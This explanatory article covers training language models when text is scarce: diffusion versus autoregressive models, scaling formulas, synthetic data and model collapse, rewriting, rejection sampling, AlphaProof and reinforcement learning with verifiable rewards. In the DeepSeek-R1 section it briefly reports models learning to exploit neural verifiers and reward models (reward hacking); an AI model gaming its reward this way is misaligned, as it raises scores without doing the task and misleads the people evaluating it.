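*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared diffusion models with ordinary autoregressive models over many passes on limited text. The autoregressive models learned faster at first but soon began to overfit, and the diffusion models overtook them when compute was plentiful.

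Critics replied that the ordinary models had lacked good regularisation. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the diffusion models' advantage to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models do as well or better with suitable regularisation. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 257-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, its loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. The diffusion model's figures are only upper bounds on its loss, so the second result is best read as a tie.

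Hiding tokens still seems to help a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary next-word models on both the original text and copies with random gaps, while keeping weight decay strong. Loss improved at all five model sizes they tried, by about as much as it would have with 1.3 times as much text. They also report that the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because guessing gives about 50%.

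### How far size can replace text

Larger models learn more from each token, so a developer short of text could build a bigger model, though the Chinchilla formula implies a limit to how much this can help.

When a developer splits compute in the best way between size and text, moving a little from one to the other leaves the loss unchanged. This happens when the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty, so the two together equal the data penalty multiplied by 1 + β/α. An infinitely large model has no size penalty. It can therefore reach the same loss with a data penalty that much larger, which means it needs less text by a factor of:

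(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is 8.5. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected values, 0.35 and 0.37, it is 7.0. Lovelace and colleagues' fit to their own single-pass runs, with exponents of 0.30 and 0.43, gives 7.9. The exponents differ considerably, but in each case even an unlimited model size would reduce the data needed by less than a factor of nine.

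Xu and colleagues doubt that the formula works when text is scarce. It adds the two penalties, which implies that halving the text raises loss by the same amount for a small model and a large one. In their experiments, where models made many passes over 100 million to 400 million tokens, the increase was greater for larger models. If that holds generally, size is a poorer substitute for text than these factors suggest.

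Repetition can be combined with size. Under Lovelace and colleagues' formula, the best single model trained with repeated passes over 200 million tokens, at the usual weight decay, matches a model of ideal size trained on a single pass over about 1.7 billion tokens, a saving of a little over eightfold. If Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving came on top, the total would be roughly fortyfold, though this estimate is crude because it combines results from different experiments.

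### The comparison with people

People learn language from far less text than that. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour would take in around 200 million tokens by adulthood. He compares this with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for the leading models, a ratio that approaches a million at the upper end. For DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 165,000.

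Kim and colleagues' training set also happens to contain 200 million tokens, so their experiments show how little current methods can do with a childhood's worth of words. Xu and colleagues' largest model, trained on half as many tokens, scored about 28% on reading questions from secondary-school English exams, where guessing gives 25%.

One objection is that evolution did most of the learning before the person was born. Patel replies that the genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning than the knowledge itself. He adds that evolution can't explain why a model that has finished pre-training still needs so many examples of each new skill, when an educated adult needs only a few.

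The reply about the genome is convincing about stored knowledge. But under that reply, people still start with something valuable, and a good way of learning might take up very little space in the genome. If so, the comparison shows that a much better method of learning from the text exists, but not what that method is or that the text contains too little information.

Another objection is that people also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that, with the senses included, a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. He answers that blind or deaf people miss much of this input and are just as intelligent. Deaf people who rely on sign language and reading may also take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

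This answer is weaker, because a blind person still hears and touches, and a deaf person still sees. The examples show only that a person can do without one of these senses at a time. The size of the gap depends on whether sensory experience counts. If a person's experience amounts to 100 billion tokens, DeepSeek's training set is only about 330 times as large, and a fortyfold saving would close much of that gap. If only the 200 million tokens of language count, the same saving would still leave a gap of about 4,000 times.

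Patel also considers whether models could catch up with the brain by growing. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and he guesses that leading models have around 5 trillion parameters. Growing might therefore help if a synapse does roughly the job of a parameter. But he argues from the Chinchilla formula that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. His estimate agrees with the calculation above, though it assumes that a formula fitted to today's models would also describe vastly larger ones.

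Patel accepts that inefficient learning may not hold AI back commercially. It would be impractical to train a person who had to read every public program on the internet before writing one, but a developer can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. This works for common tasks, where a developer can gather enough examples to make up for slow learning. Patel says that supplying those examples currently takes at least hundreds of specialists for each skill.

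## Text written by models

A developer who runs short of human-written text can have a model write more, but it isn't obvious why this would help. A model computes its output from its parameters, the prompt and some random numbers, so unless the prompt supplies something new, the output can't contain facts missing from the model's training data. If that data doesn't include the height of a church tower, the model can only guess it, and a second model trained on the output learns the guess.

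Training text written by a model is known as synthetic data, and it can be useful in at least three ways. First, it can transfer knowledge from one model to another that lacks it. For example, a large model trained on physics papers can write a textbook, and a small model can learn physics from the textbook without training on the papers. This helps developers who are behind, but it offers little to the developer of the strongest model.

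Rewriting can also make facts easier to learn. A fact that appears once, halfway down a long forum post, may reappear as a question and answer, a row in a table and a step in a tutorial. The model then sees the same information in several wordings and is less likely to memorise one of them. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly ask a model to restate a web page in the style of Wikipedia, turn a page of mathematics into a textbook passage, or summarise a long source. The paper cites two results by Maini and colleagues which suggest that the rewriter doesn't need much knowledge. In 2024, a rewriter with 1.8 billion parameters gave most of the benefit of one with 7 billion. In 2025, the benefit stopped growing once the rewriter had about 3 billion.

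Finally, selecting among a model's answers adds information from outside the model. If a model writes 16 different answers and an expert keeps the correct one, the choice adds at most four bits. A program can replace the expert when it can check the answers. But selection can't restore something the model never writes.

### How rare things disappear

The best-known warning about synthetic data concerns training on unfiltered model output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model learns from the previous model's output. Rare cases disappear first, and after enough generations the output looks little like the original data. They call this model collapse.

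This happens even to a model that learns perfectly. Imagine 100 sentences about orders in a café, of which 90 mention tea, 9 coffee and 1 soup. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new sentences, which are used to train the next model. The chance that none of them mentions soup is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and if none does, no later model can bring it back. The chance that soup has disappeared rises to about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. In the long run it approaches 99%, because eventually every sentence mentions the same order, and there is a 1% chance that this order is soup.

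A bigger collection of text doesn't protect the rarest facts. A fact that appears in one sentence out of a million still has a 37% chance of vanishing when a model writes a million new sentences. If the fact appears in ten of the original sentences, the chance of it vanishing falls to about 1 in 22,000.

Real models add mistakes of their own. Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They gave it each passage of 64 tokens, had it write the next 64, and trained the next generation of the model on the results. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

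### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

Developers keep old web text when they train a new model, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of using model-written text in each generation, either replacing the old text with it or adding it to the old text. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Loss rose with each generation when they replaced the old text, but stayed level or fell when they kept everything.

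Keeping everything also gives later models more text to learn from, which could have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers replaced the old text with increasing amounts of purely synthetic text. Loss still rose, though more slowly, so the original stories were what prevented the decline. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the starting data, whoever wrote it.)

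The researchers also proved a version of this result for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation adds some random error. If new data replace the old, these errors add up, and after 100 generations the squared error is 100 times that of the first model. If all the data stay, the output of generation i makes up 1/i of the data when it is added, and its contribution to the squared error falls to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the error never grows by more than 65%. If each generation trains on only synthetic data but uses more of it than the last, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches about 5.2 after 100 generations and grows without limit.

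Keeping the original data worked less well for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of small models on photographs of faces, and the error still rose slowly. The later models still drew varied faces, but stopped drawing details such as glasses.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one case, the error of an image model doubled over five generations and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen at all. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same chart and disagreed, because the error had stopped rising.

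Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that synthetic text on the web won't make future models useless, but that some rare content will be lost, and nobody knows how much or how fast. Two of them also worked on the 2024 paper with Gerstgrasser, so this isn't an independent assessment. Schaeffer's group calculates that, with as much text as the web holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This is reassuring only about total collapse, because rare content can disappear much earlier. In the café example, soup has probably gone after two generations, long before tea takes over completely.

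They also note that the share of web text written by humans is shrinking and may approach zero. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. This is nearly 50 trillion tokens a year, or half the distinct usable text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for the searchable web, although only part of that output is published. Developers who kept older copies of the web have text from before models were writing at this scale.

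Later work has made the reassurance more conditional:

- *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives how much weight newly collected human data must have in each generation to prevent collapse.
- *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping all the data is enough for well-behaved models, but also constructs models that collapse badly anyway.
- *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey, takes a darker view and warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

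The researchers agree that training only on the previous model's output is harmful and that human data helps. They disagree about how much synthetic data is safe, partly because they measure harm differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), for example, counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. That standard is of little use to a developer who has no more natural data and needs to know whether training on synthetic text is better than training on the same human text again.

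### A formula for rewriting

Roberts and colleagues tested this for rewritten text. They extended the Chinchilla formula so that it also predicts how a model's loss depends on the share of rewrites in its training text:

L(N, D, R, T) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are the Chinchilla penalties. R is the share of training tokens that come from rewrites, and T is the number of distinct tokens of natural text available.

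E(R) replaces the constant E, the lowest possible loss, and depends on the mixture:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

λₙ measures how much of the test text resembles natural web pages, and λₛ measures how much resembles rewrites. ρₙ measures how well rewrites cover the part of the test text that natural text covers better, and ρₛ measures how well natural text covers the part that rewrites cover better. As R grows, the model trains on less natural text, which raises the loss through the λₙ term, and on more rewrites, which lowers it through the λₛ term.

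F is a penalty for repetition, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues. It applies only when the model makes more than one pass over the natural text:

F(R, D, T) = P · (1 − R)^s · max(0, (1 − R)D/T − 1)

With the fitted constants, E(R) changes as follows when natural text is plentiful. Losses are in bits per byte so that models that split text into tokens differently can be compared.

| Share of rewrites | Added loss from less natural text | Reduction from rewrites | Net change |
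|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.002 | 0.078 | −0.076 |
| 33% | 0.009 | 0.092 | −0.082 |
| 50% | 0.016 | 0.097 | −0.080 |
| 100% | 0.089 | 0.104 | −0.015 |

The first tenth brings more than 90% of the possible gain, and going beyond a third makes things worse.

Rewriting also takes compute. The rewriter reads the source and writes the new version, which takes about 4 operations per rewriter parameter for each token. The total budget is therefore 6ND + 4NᵣRD, where Nᵣ is the rewriter's parameter count.

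### When natural text is plentiful

The first experiments used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and rewrites of those pages by SmolLM2, an openly available model with 1.7 billion parameters. SmolLM2 had turned each page into a mathematical explanation, a list of questions and answers, a table or a tutorial. Roberts and colleagues trained about 600 models with different amounts of compute and shares of rewrites, fitted the formula, and used it to find the best share for each amount of compute. The best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22.

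Most of this rise happens because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as the budget grows. At the smallest budget, the best model has about 290 million parameters, so producing a rewritten token takes almost four times as much compute as training on it. At 10^22 FLOP, the best model has 22 billion parameters but the rewriter is the same size, so producing the token adds only 5% to the compute for training on it. If rewriting took no compute, the formula would give an ideal share of 33% at every budget.

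The researchers then trained four models with 10^22 FLOP each, 33 times the largest budget used to make the forecast. The model trained on data with 32% rewrites came within 1.1% of its predicted loss. Paloma is a collection of 16 kinds of text, mostly from the web and social media. The last column shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Share of rewrites | Loss on Paloma | Loss on mathematics | Loss on code | Questions answered correctly |
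|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |

The large gains in mathematics and code probably come from what SmolLM2, the model that did the rewriting, had already learned. It was trained on special collections of both, while FineWeb-Edu contains little of either. Programming languages alone account for a third of the gain on Paloma. Rewrites made no real difference on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, and helped little on the multiple-choice questions, many of which test factual knowledge.

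Roberts and colleagues also asked whether a model trained on rewrites can surpass the rewriter. Their model with 32% rewrites had a lower loss than the rewriter, SmolLM2, on 10 of Paloma's 16 sources, after about a tenth as much training compute. This shows that the rewriter's ability isn't a strict ceiling, but the result is weaker than it sounds. The new model has 13 times as many parameters as SmolLM2, and the model trained only on natural text already beat SmolLM2 on six sources. The comparison also uses the instruction-following version of SmolLM2, which is slightly worse at predicting ordinary text than the earlier version. The new model has a lower loss than that earlier version on only three sources, and its average loss across Paloma is slightly higher than that of either version.

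### When natural text runs short

The second set of experiments is closer to the situation of a leading developer, who has limited text and no stronger model to learn from. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and trained models with 550 million, 837 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They first trained a rewriter of each size on one pass over the same text.

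A model that has only been pre-trained doesn't follow instructions well, so the researchers showed each rewriter 4,000 examples of good rewrites by GLM-5.2, a far stronger model. These examples came to 7 million tokens, or 0.14% of the natural text, so they could pass on little of GLM-5.2's knowledge. The rewriter then produced many versions of each document in the same four styles. The final models trained on each version only once but could train on the natural text several times.

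At every size, the best model trained on a mixture of natural text and rewrites beat the best model trained on natural text alone. With 3 billion parameters and enough compute for 24 passes over the natural text, a model trained only on that text overfitted and ended with a loss of 1.51. Stopping it at its best point would have given 1.24. The best mixture contained 71% rewrites and gave a loss of about 1.16. The model trained on it made nearly five passes over the natural text and also trained on 58 billion tokens of rewrites.

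This is the clearest evidence that rewriting helps even when the rewriter knows nothing extra. Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave the 1-billion-parameter model rewrites from the 3-billion-parameter rewriter, and the better rewriter closed at most 22% of the gap between the two model sizes at the best mixtures. The benefit seems to come mainly from varied wording, which gives the model another chance to learn the content without making a particular sentence easier to memorise. Hiding random tokens had a similar effect in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

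The size of the advantage is less certain. Roberts and colleagues scaled up their training settings from a small model trained on 2.5 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues showed that settings chosen for repeated text can greatly reduce overfitting, so a model trained only on natural text might have come closer with better tuning. The advantage also varied by subject. Rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but the 3-billion-parameter model was better at question answering when trained on natural text alone, until the budget exceeded six passes.

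Rewriting can also introduce errors. One source text describes engineered "predator" bacteria that kill their prey with a chemical signal instead of eating them, but in the 837-million-parameter model's rewrite, the bacteria eat their prey. The researchers found several such errors in their published examples but didn't measure how common they were. A model can get better at predicting text on average while learning some false statements, so the lower losses don't show whether it has become more reliable.

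### How far rewriting could stretch the supply

The formula predicted well across a 33-fold increase in compute, but Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 50,000 times the compute of the largest run, which took 10^22 FLOP. The second set of experiments used 5 billion tokens, 1/20,000 of the distinct text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for the searchable web.

Rewriting helps less when the natural text is better. When Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a stronger collection of web text, the best share of rewrites fell to about 8% and the estimated gain fell from 0.082 to 0.006 bits per byte. Leading developers filter their text carefully, so their gains may be closer to the lower figure while they still have fresh text. But the researchers tested DCLM only with plentiful text, and rewrites might help more once a developer has to repeat even very good text many times.

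Researchers disagree about whether the gains last as models grow. Qin and colleagues (2026) forecast, based on models of up to 600 million parameters, that paraphrases would stop helping models above 7 billion. Roberts and colleagues cite this forecast and report a result that contradicts it: rewrites lowered the loss of their own 22-billion-parameter model from 1.061 to 0.983. But a larger model can benefit from rewrites and still gain little from adding more of them. In an earlier study by Qin and colleagues (2025), the benefit of synthetic mathematics text levelled off at about 300 billion tokens. Under the formula for rewriting, even with unlimited compute and natural text, the best mixture lowers the remaining loss only from 0.81 to 0.72.

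Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. Roberts and colleagues describe rewrites as a standard ingredient of pre-training collections. FinePhrase, the public collection from which they took SmolLM2's rewrites, contains about 338 million rewrites in each of its four styles. Almost half of Trinity Large's training text is synthetic, well above the 32% that Roberts and colleagues found best for general text at their largest budget. OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed enough about GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra for outsiders to work out how much of their training text is synthetic.

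## Training on answers a program can check

A model that solves a mathematics problem only once in ten attempts can still produce many correct solutions, as long as a program can recognise them. Suppose it attempts each of 7,500 problems 32 times. About 24,000 of the 240,000 attempts will be correct, and a program with an answer key can find those in seconds. The developer then trains the model on them, without paying anyone to write a solution. With more computing power, the model can make more attempts and so produce more training data.

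### Keeping the solutions that pass

Researchers call this method rejection sampling. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran it as a loop. They gave GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, ten worked examples and had it reason through the 9,741 training questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the original GPT-J on it, and used the improved model to attempt the questions again.

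The loop can't teach the model from questions it never gets right, because the filter discards every attempt. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave GPT-J the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and deleted the hint before training. The final model answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained on the answers alone and 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

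Checking answers against a key doesn't separate sound reasoning from lucky guesses. Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so if a model knew half the answers and guessed the rest, one in six of its correct answers would be a guess. Hints can make this worse. In early experiments reported in *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

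They ran the loop without hints on PaLM 2, a family of Google models, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming tasks. The models improved more from their own filtered solutions than from solutions people had written. The loop could keep generating solutions but not new problems, and the gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were overfitting to so few problems.

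Rejection sampling also discards wrong attempts, which a model could learn from. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) follow wrong attempts with a prompt to reconsider and then a correct attempt, so that the training text includes recovery from errors. They report better results than with ordinary rejection sampling, especially on hard problems with long solutions.

### Problems made together with their proofs

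In some fields, a program can produce the problems as well as check the answers. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a program to generate training problems for AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves geometry theorems.

The researchers began with nearly a billion random geometric figures. A deduction engine, which applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra, worked out everything that followed from each figure. For each conclusion, the software then traced back to find which facts about the figure and which steps were needed to reach it. Those facts and the conclusion make a problem, and the steps are its proof. Removing duplicates left more than 100 million problems with proofs, all of them correct because every step follows from a rule.

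The engine can't find every proof on its own, because many proofs need a point that the problem doesn't mention. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side. Some of the random figures contained points that the proof used but that weren't needed to state the conclusion. Trinh and colleagues moved these points out of the problem and into the proof, so that a language model trained on the proofs would learn to add them. About 9 million proofs had such points. To solve a new problem, the model adds a point and the engine deduces what it can, repeating until they find a proof or run out of time.

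AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, none of which appeared in its training data. Its engine alone solved 14, or 18 with human-written rules for choosing extra points. The best earlier method solved 10.

Random generation is wasteful, though, because only about 0.05% of the synthetic proofs (roughly 50,000 out of 100 million) were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the olympiad problems. The method also requires an engine that can derive consequences by itself, and few subjects have one. Even in geometry, the system's language could express only 75% of the olympiad problems the researchers considered.

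### Searching for proofs with Lean

A proof checker can verify much more of mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and a small program at its core confirms that each step follows from the ones before. That program can very reliably check the proofs a model writes, though it doesn't find proofs itself.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learns to write Lean proofs. DeepMind pre-trained its 3-billion-parameter network with about 50 passes over 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, hiding parts of the text to limit memorising. The network then learned from 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs.

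In the main stage, AlphaProof searched for its own proofs. The network suggested next steps, Lean applied them and returned what remained to be proved, and the search continued along the most promising branches. The network trained on every completed proof but not on failed attempts.

This stage needed far more problems than people had ever written in Lean. DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about 1 million mathematics problems written in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the first translation was right only 60% of the time. Mistranslations did little harm in training because they were usually still precise statements, and AlphaProof could learn from them by proving or disproving them.

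The same method can produce training data for a single problem. When AlphaProof could not solve a problem, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of it, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof trained on those. On past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% using ordinary search with 12 hours per problem on one TPU, Google's AI chip. Training on variants raised this to 53.9% with 50 TPU-days per problem and 58.3% with 500.

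At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days of training on variants of each problem it solved.

Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. At its best on past olympiads, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of number theory problems and 72.6% of algebra problems, but only 20.3% of combinatorics problems. The translator's success rate was also lowest in combinatorics, at 33.3%, compared with 76.9% in number theory and 81.3% in algebra. AlphaProof may therefore have had too few good combinatorics problems to practise on, though combinatorics could simply be harder both to translate and to prove.

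### One step of RLVR

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which Lambert co-wrote. Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call the method "RL with ground truth rewards". But that name suggests there is a single correct answer, when many different programs can pass the same tests.

The Tülu 3 team used an existing algorithm, PPO, which usually trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. DeepSeek's alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does without the second network by comparing several attempts at the same task. One training step goes like this:

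1. The developer draws a task, such as adding up the prime numbers below 20.
2. The model makes a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts including the reasoning.
3. The verifier gives each rollout a reward, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training software computes each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group.
5. An update to the parameters makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

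Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the advantage of rollout i as:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, so the two successes together count for as much as the six failures. (This uses the population standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by seven instead of eight when averaging the squared deviations would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

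Rare results count for more. If only one of the eight rollouts is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65, and if only one is wrong, its advantage is −2.65. Lambert describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

The update then increases the following objective:

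J = average over the group of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

ρᵢ is the probability that the current model gives to the rollout, divided by the probability it had when the model produced it. The "clip" function keeps this ratio within limits. With ε = 0.2, for example, making a correct rollout more than 20% likelier brings no further benefit, which prevents one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. KL measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving.

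RLVR differs from rejection sampling in two main ways. It also trains on wrong attempts, making them less likely, and it keeps drawing new attempts from the latest model instead of generating a large collection in advance. Both methods give every step in an attempt the same credit, so an unnecessary detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

### When every attempt fails

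If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the numerator of each rollout's advantage zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing about the task even though the eight attempts used computing power. The same thing happens when all eight succeed.

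A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance (1 − 0.999⁸) of at least one success in a group of eight. On average, it would need about 125 groups to get one it could learn from. The table shows how often a group contains both successes and failures.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
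| 10% or 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Larger groups help, but at a success rate of 0.1% even a group of 64 attempts usually produces no success to learn from. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves some of the time. AlphaProof's scheduling software did this automatically. It favoured problems that were new or had mixed results, gave more search time to problems after failures, and lowered the priority of those that remained unsolved.

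This also helps explain why RLVR became successful when it did. Lambert reports that several sources date its success on reasoning to about 2024 onwards, with the leading models of that period. This suggests that a model must already have some ability for the training to work, since a weaker model would have too few successes to reinforce.

Another remedy is to make the task temporarily easier. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put two solved examples in front of half the tasks at the start of training, then gradually reduced that share to zero. They tested this on Q, a programming language used in finance with little public code. Their 7-billion-parameter model had already trained on Q text but solved none of the 136 test problems before reinforcement learning.

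| | Valid Q code | Tests passed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with examples at first | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

Ordinary GRPO made the progress it did because the researchers gave partial credit for each test passed, so even an incorrect program could receive some reward. The model mostly learned to write valid code. With examples, its code was valid slightly less often, but it solved five times as many problems.

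The method is less dependable than this result suggests. When Agashe and colleagues combined it with a different algorithm on five kinds of puzzle, it improved results on three and worsened them on two. It also needs a few solved examples before the model can learn from the remaining problems. They used 50 verified programs for Q and, for each kind of puzzle, 20 examples of reasoning written by GPT-5.2.

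### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it built to test how much RLVR could achieve without worked solutions. Developers usually train a model on human-written examples of reasoning before they start reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues skipped that step and applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base, the company's pre-trained model.

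The tasks came from mathematics, programming and logic. Simple rules checked final answers against an answer key or programs against tests, and a second reward of equal weight encouraged the model to separate its reasoning from its answer. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network as the verifier because they had found that models learn to exploit one during long training. Raising the score without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

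Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of this gain came late in training, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of a rollout to 65,536 tokens. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew much longer and came to include checking its work and trying other approaches, although the training didn't directly reward either.

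R1-Zero learned without worked solutions after pre-training, but it started from a model that had already learned enough from text to succeed fairly often. If every question had the starting success rate of 15.6%, 93% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one correct answer.

R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use because it mixed English with Chinese and its reasoning was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek combined RLVR with other kinds of training, and Guo and colleagues published scores for each stage. The benchmarks included LiveCodeBench, which contains programming problems, and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to everyday requests.

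| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RLVR only | 77.9% | 50.0% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning | 59.0% | 57.5% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | RLVR | 74.0% | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Filtered solutions and general text | 78.1% | 64.6% | 62.1% |
| R1 | RLVR and rewards for general requests | 79.8% | 65.9% | 87.6% |

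DeepSeek trained Dev1 and Dev3 from the base model, Dev2 from Dev1, and R1 from Dev3. For Dev3, it returned to rejection sampling and kept the best of Dev2's solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, puts the resulting training set at about 800,000 examples, including the general text.

Between Dev1 and Dev2, training on checkable tasks raised the mathematics score by 15 points. The score on everyday requests rose by less than 6 points, but the gain in programming, which is also checkable, was within half a point of that, so checkable tasks didn't consistently gain more than others. The big gain on everyday requests came in the last stage, when DeepSeek added rewards from networks trained to predict which answers people would prefer. It used these rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked reward hacking.

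### How large the stage has become

Lambert's list of reasoning models from 2025 includes several that used "large-scale" reinforcement learning, but the term covers very different amounts of computing power. His clearest figure is for Olmo 3.1 Think, an openly documented model with 32 billion parameters. Its final training run took nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs, or about 6,000 GPU-days. AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, but the chips differ, and AlphaProof is an unusual case because it runs many proof searches.

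Neither figure shows how much compute the leading companies use for this stage in 2026, because Olmo is a research model and AlphaProof does only mathematics. Outsiders therefore still can't easily check the claim that reinforcement learning now uses about as much compute as pre-training, which is the starting premise of the Effective Altruism Forum post on Sutskever's interview.

### Tasks instead of worked solutions

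Guo and colleagues conclude that better reasoning depends mainly on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not on large amounts of human annotation. This makes tasks the scarce input, rather than worked solutions. STaR needed only ten worked examples at the start and R1-Zero needed none after pre-training, but both needed thousands of questions with known answers.

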